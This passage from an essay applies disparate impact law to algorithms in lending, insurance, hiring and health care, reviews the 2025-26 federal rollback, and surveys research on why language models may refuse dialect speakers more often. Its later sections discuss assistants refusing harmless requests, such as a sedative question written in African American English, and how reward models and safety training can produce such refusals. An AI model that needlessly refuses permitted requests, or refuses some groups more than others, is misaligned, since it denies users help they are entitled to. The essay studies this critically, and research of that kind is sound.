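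European courts require proportionality. In *Bilka-Kaufhaus* (1986), a West German department store kept most part-time workers, who were largely women, out of its pension scheme. The Court of Justice held that the store had to show that the exclusion met a real need, was suited to meeting it, and was necessary. In *CHEZ*, the case about electricity meters in a Roma district, the Court added that even if no other measure would stop tampering as effectively, the Bulgarian judges had to consider whether the harm to the residents was out of proportion to the aim. US law has no formal equivalent of this last step. However badly a practice hurts a group, an American employer that proves business necessity wins if the plaintiff cannot offer an alternative.

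The final stage concerns less discriminatory alternatives, as in *Dothard v. Rawlinson* (1977). Alabama required prison guards to be at least five feet two inches tall and weigh at least 120 pounds, which excluded about 41% of women and less than 1% of men. The state said guards needed to be strong. The Court replied that Alabama could test applicants' strength directly.

| Stage | US employment | US housing | Britain and the EU |
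|---|---|---|---|
| Practice | Employee names it, or shows that the process cannot be separated | Plaintiff points to a policy | Claimant names a provision, criterion or practice |
| Disparity | Employee proves that the practice causes it | Plaintiff meets the "robust causality" standard | Claimant proves the disadvantage; in Britain she need not explain it |
| Justification | Employer proves job-relatedness and business necessity | Defendant explains the valid interest that the policy serves | Defendant proves that the practice suits a legitimate aim |
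| Alternative | Employee shows one that the employer refuses to adopt | Plaintiff shows one that meets the defendant's needs | Defendant proves that nothing less harmful would do |

### Credit: leaving out race changes little

A credit model predicts how likely an applicant is to default. Zip codes are the oldest troublesome proxy for race, and education is a newer one. In 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, obtained quotes from the online lender Upstart for hypothetical borrowers who differed only in where they studied. A graduate of Howard, a historically Black university, would have paid about $3,500 more over five years on a $30,000 loan than a graduate of New York University.

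Gillis (2022) argues in *The Input Fallacy* that excluding race from a lending model, as lenders usually do, achieves little. She used mortgage data to simulate a lender that sets prices by machine learning. Disparities persisted when race was excluded because the remaining variables together carried much of the same information. Removing the variables most closely linked to race did not solve the problem either. Gillis concludes that regulators should examine the prices a model produces for a realistic set of borrowers and focus less on its inputs.

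Searching for a different model is more promising. Many models can predict default about equally well and still approve different people. Suppose $h_0$ is the lender's current model, $L$ measures prediction error and $D$ measures the disparity between groups. The lender then looks for the model $h$ that solves

$$\min_{h} D(h)\quad\text{subject to}\quad L(h)\le L(h_0)+\varepsilon$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the loss of accuracy the lender has to tolerate, and its value is a legal question rather than a technical one. Until July 2026, the official commentary on Regulation B, the federal rule on credit discrimination, allowed a practice with a disparate impact if the lender had a sound business reason for it and no less disparate method could "reasonably" serve that purpose "as well". The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, reproduces the text in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity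 Act Protections in Regulation B*. The words "as well" suggest an $\varepsilon$ of about zero, though "reasonably" leaves room for a larger one.

From 2020 to 2024, Upstart let a civil rights law firm, Relman Colfax, test its lending model. The firm found that the model approved Black applicants less often, and it identified an alternative with a smaller gap. Upstart and the firm never agreed on how to decide whether the alternative was accurate enough.

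In *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024), Black, Koepke and colleagues propose that companies have a duty to search for less discriminatory models. Under the traditional rule, the plaintiff must propose the alternative, but she has neither the data nor the software to find one. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas warn in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) that comparing models only on the data used to build them is unreliable. A lender that tries thousands of models will probably find one that looks fairer on that data by chance but is no fairer to next year's applicants.

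### Insurance: an accurate price can still be unequal

Insurance law, which in the United States is mostly state law, has traditionally treated a price as unfair only when two people with the same expected claim costs pay different amounts. Under this standard, an insurer can fairly charge more to a group with higher expected costs. A limit on proxies conflicts with this principle because it can stop an insurer from using a factor that accurately predicts claims.

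In a 2007 study of credit scores in car insurance, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) measured both the racial disparity and how much of it came from the scores acting as a proxy. Using the scores raised the average predicted risk of Black drivers by 10% and of Hispanic drivers by 4.2%. When the FTC's analysts controlled for race, ethnicity and neighborhood income, the increases were still 8.9% and 3.5%. Only about a ninth of the increase for Black drivers was therefore a proxy effect under the usefulness test that Prince and Schwarcz propose. Removing that part would leave Black drivers paying nearly all of the extra cost, so a legislature that wants to change the result has to object to the disparity itself.

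The EU bars insurers from charging men and women different prices, even when statistics support the difference. The Court of Justice struck down an exemption that had allowed this in *Test-Achats* (2011), and the ban has applied to new contracts since December 2012.

Colorado's 2021 statute takes a middle course on insurers' use of external consumer data, such as credit scores and shopping habits, and the algorithms that use them. An insurer discriminates unfairly if the data correlate with race or another listed trait and produce a disproportionately negative outcome that "exceeds the reasonable correlation" to the insurance practice, including expected losses. This test resembles disparate impact with the justification written into the definition. It doesn't require proof of intent, and it excuses a disparity that is linked strongly enough to claims.

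The state also tried to turn that standard into a procedure. Life insurers rarely ask about race, so a draft testing rule from 2023 would have had them estimate it from customers' names and addresses, then compare approval rates and prices across the estimated groups. If they found a statistically significant gap of at least five percentage points in approvals, or 5% in price, they would have to run more tests to find out which data were responsible. Unlike the statute, the draft set a numerical threshold, although five points is no less arbitrary than Swisher's 0.1 bits.

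### Hiring: the employer has to show that the test works

An employer trying to predict how well an applicant would do the job usually has less data than a bank, because good work is often harder to record than a missed loan payment. Employment law deals with this by requiring validation, which means evidence that a selection test measures something needed for the job. Guidelines that federal agencies adopted in 1978 accept three kinds of evidence. An employer can show that high scorers later do better work, that the test is a sample of the work itself, such as typing for a typist, or that it measures a trait the job requires.

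Validation can easily become a formality. In *Albemarle Paper v. Moody* (1975), a paper mill hired an expert shortly before trial to compare workers' test scores with supervisors' ratings. The Supreme Court rejected the study, partly because nobody could tell what standard the supervisors had used. The study also covered mainly experienced white workers near the top of the mill's job ladders, although the mill gave the tests to applicants for jobs near the bottom.

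Software that learns from past decisions has the same weakness. Reuters reported in 2018 that Amazon had scrapped an experimental recruiting tool after training it on ten years of résumés, most of them from men. The tool marked down résumés that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club", and those from graduates of two women's colleges. Engineers made it ignore those terms but could not rule out that it would find others. More recent claims over screening software, such as *Mobley v. Workday*, are still in court.

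Employers also take a risk if they correct a disparity too late. New Haven, Connecticut, discarded the results of a firefighter promotion exam after seeing that hardly any Black candidates would be promoted. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court held, five to four, that this was disparate treatment of the mostly white firefighters who had done well. To justify discarding the results, the city needed a strong basis in evidence that it would otherwise lose a disparate impact suit. The Court said that an employer may consider how to make a test fair to every group before anyone takes it. By analogy, a developer is probably safer retraining a model before release than overriding its decisions after learning whom they favor.

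### Health care: an accurate prediction of the wrong thing

A model can harm a group even when none of its inputs look suspicious, if its designers choose the wrong outcome to predict. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines software that US health systems used to select patients for extra help with complex conditions. The software did not use race. It predicted each patient's future medical costs, on the theory that sicker people cost more, and its predictions were about equally accurate for Black and white patients.

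But American health systems spend less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, partly because Black patients have worse access to care. In the hospital system that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, the difference was about $1,800 a year per patient. Black patients therefore had to be sicker to get the same score. At the score that automatically identified patients for the program, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients. When the researchers trained a model to predict the number of active chronic conditions instead of costs, the Black share of the highest-risk group rose from 14.1% to 26.7%.

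Removing proxies for race from the inputs would not have fixed the problem, which was the choice of what to predict. A court following the usual stages could have addressed it, because the better target was a less discriminatory alternative and served the program's stated purpose more directly. A plaintiff would need evidence like the study's. The researchers had records of how ill the patients were, whatever score the software had given them, so they could check the scores against actual illness.

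### The federal retreat

Federal agencies used to enforce much of this law, but they have been giving up that role since 2025. An executive order that President Trump issued on April 23 of that year, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (Federal Register, 2025), made it US policy to eliminate disparate impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". Trump ordered every agency to deprioritize enforcement, review pending cases within 45 days and review existing court orders within 90 days. The Leadership Conference, a civil rights coalition, argues in *Trump's Executive Order* that this pushed agencies to ask courts to lift consent decrees they had already won.

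The order also revoked presidential approvals, dating from 1966 and 1973, for parts of the Justice Department's rules under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which covers recipients of federal money. It directed the Attorney General to start repealing or amending other agencies' versions, including those of the departments of Education, Transportation, and Health and Human Services. The Justice Department repealed its own disparate impact provisions in December 2025, and the Education Department has since done the same. Private plaintiffs have been unable to sue under the Title VI disparate impact rules since *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), so only the agencies could enforce them, and repealing a rule ends that enforcement.

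Other agencies acted under their own statutes:

- In August 2025 the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which supervises banks, deleted disparate impact from its examination manual. It now evaluates lending discrimination "only through evidence of disparate treatment", according to OBA's *Disparate impact deleted from FDIC exam manual* (2025).
- On January 14, 2026, the Department of Housing and Urban Development proposed to repeal its disparate impact regulation, as NCLC notes. The Fair Housing Act would still allow the claims, because *Inclusive Communities* interpreted the statute itself.
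- On April 22, 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) published a new version of Regulation B, which took effect on July 21.
- On August 7, 2026, the FTC announced that it would no longer bring claims based on disparate impact or "unfair discrimination". The law firm behind Husch Blackwell's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact and "Unfair Discrimination" Enforcement* adds that the FTC will continue to bring disparate treatment claims over credit.
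- In October 2026 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) was close to withdrawing its decades-old guidelines on avoiding inadvertent discrimination in hiring. It had sent the proposal to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) deleted the "effects test", Regulation B's name for disparate impact. The agency reports that it received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted the rule exactly as proposed. Neutral criteria now violate Regulation B only if they function as proxies "designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging individuals" because of a protected characteristic. A lender that uses zip codes to avoid Black borrowers is still liable, but one whose model learns the same pattern by itself probably isn't.

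The CFPB's main argument is about the wording of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. In *Inclusive Communities*, the Supreme Court accepted disparate impact claims under laws whose wording covers the effects of actions as well as the intentions behind them. Title VII covers practices that "otherwise adversely affect" an employee, and the Fair Housing Act covers conduct that would "otherwise make unavailable" a home. The credit statute only forbids a creditor to "discriminate" against an applicant "on the basis of" race and other traits. Earlier regulators had relied on congressional committee reports, including a 1976 Senate report that named *Griggs* as a guide. The CFPB replies that these reports cannot add words that Congress left out of the statute.

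NCLC counters that *Griggs* itself used the phrase "on the basis of" when discussing disparate impact, and that regulators and judges had accepted such claims in credit for 50 years. Other critics make the better argument that the Fair Housing Act's separate section on home loans also lacks any wording about effects, yet the Court held in *Inclusive Communities* that it covers disparate impact. The CFPB answers that the same section exempts property appraisers who consider factors other than race. That exemption would be pointless if only intentional discrimination were illegal, and the credit statute has nothing similar. The distinction is reasonable, but it depends on a holding that, by the CFPB's own account, the Court did little to explain.

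The lower courts have not settled whether the credit statute allows disparate impact claims. Two federal appeals courts found that it does, though the Supreme Court vacated one of those decisions on other grounds. Two other appeals courts assumed that it does without deciding the question. Judges no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute, which weakens the new rule as much as it would have weakened the old one. In *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig says it is unclear whether courts will agree with the agency.

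The other argument is constitutional. Trump's order says disparate impact creates a "near insurmountable presumption of unlawful discrimination" wherever outcomes differ, which "all but requires" businesses to balance their results by race. The CFPB argues that a lender that changes a policy to avoid a racial gap is acting because of race, and that a law that pushes lenders to do so conflicts with the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. It quotes Justice Scalia's remark in *Ricci* that disparate impact law puts "a racial thumb on the scales". Commenters replied that the Court has upheld such claims under several statutes, that lenders are not handing out a fixed number of loans, and that the CFPB had given no example of a lender that balanced by race.

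The order's description of the law is wrong, because a disparity only starts a case. The plaintiff in *Inclusive Communities* showed a large disparity and still lost. The CFPB's version of the argument has some force against a lender that chooses between two equally accurate models because of their racial results. It has much less against a plaintiff like the one in *Griggs*. Duke Power's diploma requirement did not help it pick good workers, and if the company had dropped it, every applicant would still have faced the same standard. The argument also doesn't apply equally to every trait, since the Constitution limits distinctions by age far less than distinctions by race. The *Inclusive Communities* majority had the same constitutional worry and responded by requiring stronger proof of causation, which seems a better solution than abolishing disparate impact liability.

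Fourteen state attorneys general replied to the federal government in September 2026 with *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections*. They argue that disparate impact liability is constitutional, that it covers only harm without adequate justification, and that it can expose well-disguised intentional discrimination. They are also right that neither the President nor an agency can rewrite a law that Congress passed, so employees can still bring disparate impact suits under the 1991 Act. But the state attorneys general cannot make federal agencies investigate, and Trump's order told the US Attorney General to look for grounds to challenge state disparate impact laws.

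Plaintiffs in two lawsuits are asking federal courts to overturn the credit rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance sued in Washington in May 2026, arguing that the rule contradicts the statute and that the CFPB failed to respond properly to comments. The National Urban League and an association of Massachusetts community developers sued in that state on October 29, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), a press release from the plaintiffs' side. Borrowers can still bring disparate impact claims over mortgages under the Fair Housing Act and over some other loans under state law, so a bank that lends nationally has reason to test its models.

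Opponents of the credit rule told the CFPB that borrowers need disparate impact claims most when a model makes the decision, because intent is so hard to prove. The CFPB replied that such liability could burden AI developers and users and hinder models that would expand access to credit. The FTC may go further. According to Free Press' *The FTC Has Joined the Trump Administration's War on Racial Justice*, a policy the FTC proposed in July 2026 would treat "ideologically motivated distortions" in AI output as deceptive and would threaten models that correct for bias. Free Press is an advocacy group that opposes the policy, and the FTC might not apply it that way. Even so, a developer that retrains an assistant to close a dialect gap now has to consider that a federal agency might object.

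### From loans and jobs to refusals

Much of this procedure would work for refusals if a statute covered them. The woman who asked about sleeping pills cannot name the rule that caused her refusal, because nobody wrote one. Under the reasoning in *Essop*, she would only have to show that the assistant refuses people who write in her dialect more often, that this puts Black users at a disadvantage, and that she was put at that disadvantage herself. The 1991 Act's provision on inseparable processes would help her in a similar way. If the developer said the refusals prevent overdoses, it would have to validate that claim with evidence that refusing questions in African American English prevents more overdoses than answering them.

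Removing names and stated identities from a conversation would still leave the user's grammar and choice of topics, which can act as proxies for group membership, just as dropping race from a credit model leaves other proxies in place. A model trained on people's opinions of which requests sound dangerous may learn to predict which requests alarm people rather than which ones lead to harm, much as the hospital software learned to predict spending rather than illness.

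Measuring the disparity is harder, because one user makes many requests. A mortgage applicant usually gets one decision, so it hardly matters whether a court counts people or applications. Suppose that an assistant refuses 2% of requests in standard English and 4% of requests in a dialect, that every user sends 50 requests, and that each refusal is independent of the others. If $p$ is the refusal rate per request, the chance that a user receives at least one refusal is

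$$1-(1-p)^{50}$$

About 64% of users of standard English and 87% of users of the dialect are refused at least once. The dialect's refusal rate is therefore less than 1.4 times as high when counted by user, although it is twice as high when counted by request. If the court compares answers instead of refusals, as it would compare job offers, the rates are 98% and 96%, which are nearly equal. Employment and credit law give little guidance on which measure to use.

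Real refusals will not be independent either. A few people who keep asking about the same forbidden subject can produce most of a group's refusals, so a thousand refusals spread across ten users are much weaker evidence than a thousand users refused once each. A single refusal can also be less serious than a loan denial, because a user can rephrase her question within seconds and a rejected borrower has no such option. But rephrasing is a poor remedy if she has to stop writing in her own dialect to get an answer.

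A deeper problem for justification is that nobody observes the outcome of a refused request. Banks never learn whether a rejected applicant would have repaid, but they do learn whether the people they approve repay. An assistant's developer usually learns the outcome for neither group, so it does not know whether the woman it refused or the woman it answered took a safe number of pills. The plaintiffs in *Griggs* could point to white workers without diplomas who had done the job well for years. A refused user has no comparable group to point to, and the developer cannot validate its policy against results as a bank can. Both sides would have to rely on expert judgments of whether a request was harmless, and the supervisors' ratings in *Albemarle* show that such judgments are weak evidence when nobody has defined the standard.

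Lending and AI assistance also differ in who is harmed by a mistake. A lender loses money when a borrower defaults, so it has a strong reason to use predictors that work, but when an assistant helps someone poison a relative, the relative suffers most of the harm. The developer's business needs are therefore a poor guide to how cautious it should be, and a court could not simply ask, as in a hiring case, whether the practice serves the company. It would also have to weigh the safety of third parties. The developer has only a weak incentive to avoid needless refusals, too. A bank that turns away good borrowers loses the interest they would have paid, while a developer that refuses harmless questions loses no revenue as long as the user keeps her subscription.

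## How a trained model comes to refuse some users more than others

A developer can cause unequal refusals without intending to, because a cue about the user can gain influence at several stages of training and use. The model first learns from a huge collection of text which words tend to occur together. Then people or other models rate its replies, and examples teach it what to refuse. Once the assistant is in use, separate filters may screen conversations, and a memory feature may bring in details from earlier ones. Researchers have found bias against African American English in the first two stages, but nobody seems to have traced a dialect cue through to a refusal.

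### Pretraining

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word in an enormous number of documents. If a way of writing often appears alongside certain jobs, topics or insults, the model can learn that association. Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, looked for African American English in 12 public collections of training text. Their classifier found the dialect in between 0.007% and 0.18% of documents in every collection except one of educational text, which had even less. These figures may be too high. Three native speakers read a sample from one collection and judged that more than half of the texts the classifier had flagged contained no features of the dialect. Many were lists of search terms and musicians' names.

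When the texts did contain features of African American English, the readers thought about half were unlikely to have been written by a native speaker. Most of those looked machine-written, and others came from companies imitating Black speech on social media. Developers also filter text before training on it, and 13 of the 16 automated filters that Deas and colleagues tested were more likely to remove African American English than the English associated with white Americans. The training data therefore contains little of the dialect, and some of that is imitation.

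Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, showed what older models had learned from such text. They gave 12 models tweets in African American English, such as "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and equivalents in standard English, and asked what the writer was like. Although the models were not told the writer's race, they linked the dialect to words such as "lazy" and "stupid", matched its speakers with less prestigious jobs, and more often chose the death penalty for hypothetical murderers who spoke it.

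In the same study, Hofmann and colleagues tested Appalachian English and text with random errors, and concluded that a general bias against nonstandard writing could not explain their results. This weakens an explanation a developer might give in the sedative case, that the assistant reacts to unfamiliar grammar no matter who is writing. However, a model could judge people by their dialect and still refuse them for some other reason.

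The bias persists in some newer models. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, asked three models to rate 2,019 pairs of tweets on traits such as intelligence and rudeness. The ratings favored standard English, and the gap grew when a model saw both tweets at once. An assistant usually sees one user at a time, so the smaller gap better indicates how it might treat that user. Labeling the dialect also widened the gap, whereas the models Hofmann and colleagues tested had described African Americans favorably when asked about them directly. The results may be compatible, since labeling a tweet's dialect is different from asking about a racial group.

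### Ratings and reward models

After pretraining, developers often ask people to choose the better of two replies to the same prompt. They then train a reward model, a second model that predicts those choices by giving each reply a score. If $r(x,y)$ is the score for reply $y$ to prompt $x$, the usual formula is

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))}}$$

The developer then adjusts the assistant until it tends to write replies with high scores. The score depends on the prompt as well as the reply, so the user's dialect can change the score of the same reply.

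*Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 reward models on 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse reply. It used software to translate the prompts and replies into African American English, then checked whether the models still scored the better reply higher. Accuracy fell by four percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of the models. The models also scored the translated replies lower than the originals. Results were mixed for tweets and other text written by people, with slightly more models favoring the dialect than mainstream English.

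In one of their examples, the prompt asked where the user could have a sick dog put down. In the mainstream English version, one reward model preferred a sympathetic reply that suggested talking to a vet. In the dialect version, it preferred "Sorry, but I can't assist with that." Other errors went the opposite way. When a prompt asked for a partner's iPhone PIN, another model preferred a refusal in the mainstream English version and a reply that revealed the PIN in the dialect version. The software had translated the replies as well as the prompts, so these examples cannot show whether the user's dialect or the reply's dialect made the difference.

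What counts for refusals is the difference between two scores for the same user:

$$g(x)=r(x,\text{refusal})-r(x,\text{answer})$$

Training pushes the assistant toward refusing dialect speakers more often if $g$, the reward for refusing minus the reward for answering, is larger when the prompt is in the dialect. A reward model that marks down every reply to a dialect speaker by the same amount leaves $g$ unchanged. For example, it might give a refusal 2 points and an answer 3 when the user writes in standard English, but 1 and 2 when she writes in dialect. The answer scores one point more than the refusal in both cases.

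Some training methods cancel such a penalty exactly. Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, generates several replies to one prompt and rates each against the others:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{s}$$

Here $r_i$ is the score of reply $i$, and $\bar r$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's scores. Subtracting a constant from every score lowers $\bar r$ by the same amount and does not change $s$, so $A_i$ stays the same.

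A reward model's preference for particular replies to particular users does not cancel out in GRPO training. In an experiment reported in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026), researchers sampled 16 replies to each prompt and scored them again after changing only the race or gender in the prompt. Apart from any constant preference for one group's prompts, replies earned a bonus of about 0.09 points for race and 0.15 for gender under the prompt that had produced them. GRPO would therefore reward the assistant for tailoring its replies to the user's group. The same could happen with refusals if a reward model favored cautious replies for some groups, but this experiment did not examine refusals.

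*Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (2026) describes a similar test in which three reward models scored replies to 127 questions under different user profiles. Identical replies received different scores depending on the profile. One model raised scores the most for a distressed, vulnerable user, while another lowered them the most for the same user. The paper concludes that training "blindly inherits" whichever bias the chosen reward model has. The test does not fully support this conclusion, because it compared scores for the same reply across users, not for different replies to the same user. Some or all of the bias could cancel in training.

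### Refusal examples, filters and memory

Safety training shows a model harmful requests followed by refusals, and the model may learn to refuse based on words that are common in those requests rather than on the harm itself. Suppose 80% of the training examples that mention a racial group ask for abusive content and should be refused, while only 10% of the other examples should be refused. A model that learned only this pattern would treat any mention of race as a strong reason to refuse, even when a user is just describing himself. More examples of harmless self-description could teach the model to distinguish it from requests for abuse.

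Haq and Saldías propose a shortcut of this kind to explain why one of their models refused much more often when a user said he was Black than when he used the dialect. They suggest that safety training makes a model react to explicit identity words but miss less direct signals. They measured the model's replies and did not examine its training, so this remains a hypothesis. Their dialect prompts were also chattier than the standard one, opening with "Yo" and asking for help, so tone may have contributed. If they are right, safety training would do little to explain the sedative case, in which the user never mentions her race.

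Even if the assistant itself treated everyone alike, a separate filter could produce unequal refusals by scoring dialect as more dangerous. One of the image-generator filters described earlier scored dialect this way, and the toxicity filters that Deas and colleagues tested also gave African American English worse scores. Developers use those toxicity filters to clean training data, though, so it is a guess that the filters on live chatbots have the same fault.

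*Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (Karadal and Keküllüoğlu, 2025) tested how ChatGPT's memory affects unrelated conversations. The researchers set up accounts with views typical of Republican or Democratic voters on guns, abortion, vaccination and diversity programs, then asked eight questions on other subjects in new chats. Answers to the Republican account mentioned "economy" and "local" more, while answers to the Democratic account mentioned "democracy" and "global" more. The effect was similar whether the views came from memory or from a profile the user had written. This was a small qualitative study of opinions, so it shows that memory can carry cues about a user's politics into unrelated chats, but not that it changes refusals.

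What ChatGPT saved to memory was hard to predict. It saved nothing when the researchers repeated the same statements up to ten times, and nothing from 11 messages in favor of gun rights. After a longer discussion of abortion, it saved a detailed summary of the user's views, then saved "I support DEI programs" at the first mention. A user could easily lose track of what the assistant has stored about her.

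### What a model represents about its user

As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a fact from those numbers without changing the model. If $h$ is the list of activations, the probe estimates the probability that the user belongs to group $k$ as

$$P(k\mid h)=\frac{e^{w_k\cdot h+b_k}}{\sum_j e^{w_j\cdot h+b_j}}$$

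Each group has its own weights $w_k$ and constant $b_k$, which training adjusts until the probe's guesses match known examples.

Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, trained probes on introductions in which users stated their age, gender, race or social class, or gave no such information. They ran the probes on simulated conversations in which a user asked about foods, drinks, hobbies or personality traits that people associate with a particular group. After conversations about stereotypically Asian items, the probe for Google's Gemma 2 9B classified 98.8% of users as Asian, compared with 7.4% after neutral conversations. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 24.6% and zero.

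Stating an identity did not always prevent stereotyping. When users said they were white but discussed interests associated with another race, Gemma's probe picked that race more often than white. When users who had not stated their race asked what it was, the models almost never named the stereotyped group, but some wrote stories that assumed the user belonged to it.

The probes may exaggerate what the models inferred. A probe trained to recognize "I am Asian" might also respond to "miso soup" because the words are related, even if the model has concluded nothing about the user. The conversations were also much more stereotyped than real ones.

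In real conversations, the effect nearly disappears. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues, 2026) took tens of thousands of conversations from people who had reported their own demographics, and added questions about salaries, benefits, medicine, law and politics. When Kimi K2.6, a large Chinese model, was asked to guess each user's background, its guesses about gender and English proficiency were more accurate than always naming the largest group, but its guesses about other traits were not. The advice differed only slightly between groups. When the difference in recommended salary was significant, it averaged $342 between the two most distant groups, while individual conversations could differ by up to $20,000.

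The topic of the earlier conversation predicted the advice much better than demographics did. For example, people who had discussed job searches got lower salary recommendations, and younger users discuss job searches more. The topic therefore acted partly as a proxy for demographic traits. Adding it to the statistical model typically reduced the apparent influence of those traits by about 15%.

In the study, Kimi declined to guess the user's background for 530 of 8,011 conversations, mostly about controversial subjects. The request was the same each time, so the refusals depended on what the user had talked about before. If some groups discuss controversial subjects more, the model will refuse them more often, even when it has not identified their group. Under Prince and Schwarcz's test, this would probably be ordinary disparate impact, because the subject would trigger refusals for reasons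 unrelated to the group.

### From a cue to a different answer

A probe shows that information is present in a model, but not that it affects what the model writes. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (Yan, Wu and Le, 2026) studies the link between the two in five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, but it measures film recommendations, not refusals.

GPT-4o wrote 50 sets of matched dialogues. In the cued version, the user dropped hints about race, gender or age, such as a Kwanzaa celebration or the slang "no cap". The neutral version kept the same structure but replaced the hints, and both versions ended with the user asking for five film recommendations. The hints pointed to one of nine groups: Black, Asian, White, male, female, and four age groups. The researchers measured how much the plots of the recommended films differed between versions,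 and how many more films a classifier associated with the hinted group in the cued version than in the neutral one.

They then compared the model's activations just before it answered. For layer $L$, context $C$ and final question $x$, the activation contrast is

$$\Delta \mathbf{A}_L=\mathbf{A}_L(C_{\text{cue}},x)-\mathbf{A}_L(C_{\text{neutral}},x)$$

To compare layers that work on different scales, they divided its length by the length of the activations for the question alone:

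$$s_L=\frac{\lVert\Delta \mathbf{A}_L\rVert}{\lVert\mathbf{A}_L(x)\rVert}$$

To find the layers that most influenced the output, they copied activations from the cued run into the neutral run and measured how much the next-word prediction changed. They then averaged $s_L$ over those layers.

Black and child cues shifted the recommendations of all five models, and White cues shifted none. Larger activation contrasts generally correlated with larger shifts in the recommended films, with a correlation of up to 0.87. For Black cues, the correlations with the number of associated films ranged from 0.72 to 0.85, but they were much weaker for cues that had little effect. A strong correlation is not very surprising, because the researchers had chosen layers that influence the output, where a large change should usually change the answer.

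When a dialogue contained two kinds of cue, the combined shift in film plots was 28% to 38% smaller than the sum of the separate shifts. If each cue alone moved the recommendations by 10 units, both together would move them by about 12 to 14 units, not 20. The internal contrasts combined more simply, since a weighted sum of the two separate ones reproduced much of the joint one. A few combinations behaved differently. In Llama 3 8B, replacing White cues with Black ones raised the share of race-associated films by 26 percentage points when the user also seemed female, but by only 10 points when the user seemed male. If refusals work similarly, separate tests of race and gender won't reveal how an assistant treats Black women.

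The strongest causal evidence comes from removing the signal while the model writes. Yan and colleagues averaged the contrasts for a cue to get a direction $\hat v$, a list of numbers scaled to length 1, and changed the activations in three of the models:

$$h'=(I-\alpha\,\hat v\hat v^{\top})h$$

Multiplying both sides by $\hat v^{\top}$ shows what this does to the signal:

$$\hat v^{\top}h'=(1-\alpha)\,\hat v^{\top}h$$

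At $\alpha=1$ the signal vanishes. At $\alpha=5$, the highest setting, it becomes four times as large and points the opposite way.

At that setting, the share of race-associated films recommended by Qwen3-8B fell by 9 to 13 percentage points. Using a random direction instead had almost no effect, which is good evidence that this direction affects the recommendations. But the setting reverses the signal rather than deleting it, and deletion alone would reduce the share by less. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by at most 2.8 points across the three models.

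The method was not very selective. It significantly reduced the share of films associated with the targeted trait in 7 of 18 settings, and the other trait's films stayed unchanged in only three of those. In Mistral 7B, removing the gender direction cut gender-associated films by 17 points and barely affected race-associated ones, but in Qwen3-8B, removing the race direction also removed age. Telling the models to ignore demographics usually had less effect and sometimes made the recommendations more stereotyped.

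Yan and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate a cue's demographic meaning from its subject matter. Someone who has been discussing Kwanzaa may get films about Black culture because the model is continuing the topic, not because it has inferred anything about who she is. Refusals would be a better test, since discussing a holiday gives the model no topical reason to refuse a question about pills. Yan and colleagues' method draws on *Refusal in language models is mediated by a single direction*, by Arditi and colleagues, so an obvious experiment is to check whether a dialect cue pushes activations along the refusal direction.

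### Encoding an attribute without using it

A model can represent a user's race clearly without using it in its decisions. Suppose a model makes a decision from the score $w\cdot h$, where $h$ is its activation vector, and that Black and white applicants' activations differ by a fixed vector $d$. A probe can tell the groups apart if $d$ is large enough to detect. But changing an applicant's group changes the score by $w\cdot d$, which is zero if $w$ and $d$ are at right angles. In that case the decision doesn't depend on race, however accurate the probe is.

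In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) gave Gemma 3 12B 1,500 pairs of invented mortgage applications that were identical except for a typically Black or typically white name. The model approved 27.13% of the applications with Black names and 27.27% of those with white names, and only 22 pairs got different decisions. But the average difference between the model's internal activations for the two groups grew from almost nothing in the first layer to a large value in the second-to-last, before nearly vanishing in the last.

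The researchers then amplified the difference by adding it to a middle layer at up to 40 times its normal size. This made the model reject almost all of the white-named applicants it had previously approved. Applying the difference in the opposite direction for rejected Black-named applicants rarely got them approved. Differences between names of the same race had much less effect, so the signal seems to involve race. In another model, Qwen2.5 14B, amplification mainly affected applicants with Black names instead.

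Tripathy and Buckmann conclude that a model whose decisions are equal can still contain a usable bias. That is a fair warning about what could happen if someone modified the model, but it is weak evidence about the decisions the model actually made. The natural difference was only about 1% as large as the activations, so multiplying it by 40 creates a state that no ordinary application would. A loan officer does not discriminate merely by knowing an applicant's race. Likewise, an assistant that could work out a user's race but answers her as it answers everyone else should not count as discriminating.

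### How an assistant differs from a credit model

The mortgage experiment is easy to interpret because it made a language model behave like a credit model. Every application had the same fields, and the software allowed only two answers, approve or deny, so the researchers could compare the scores for those answers directly.

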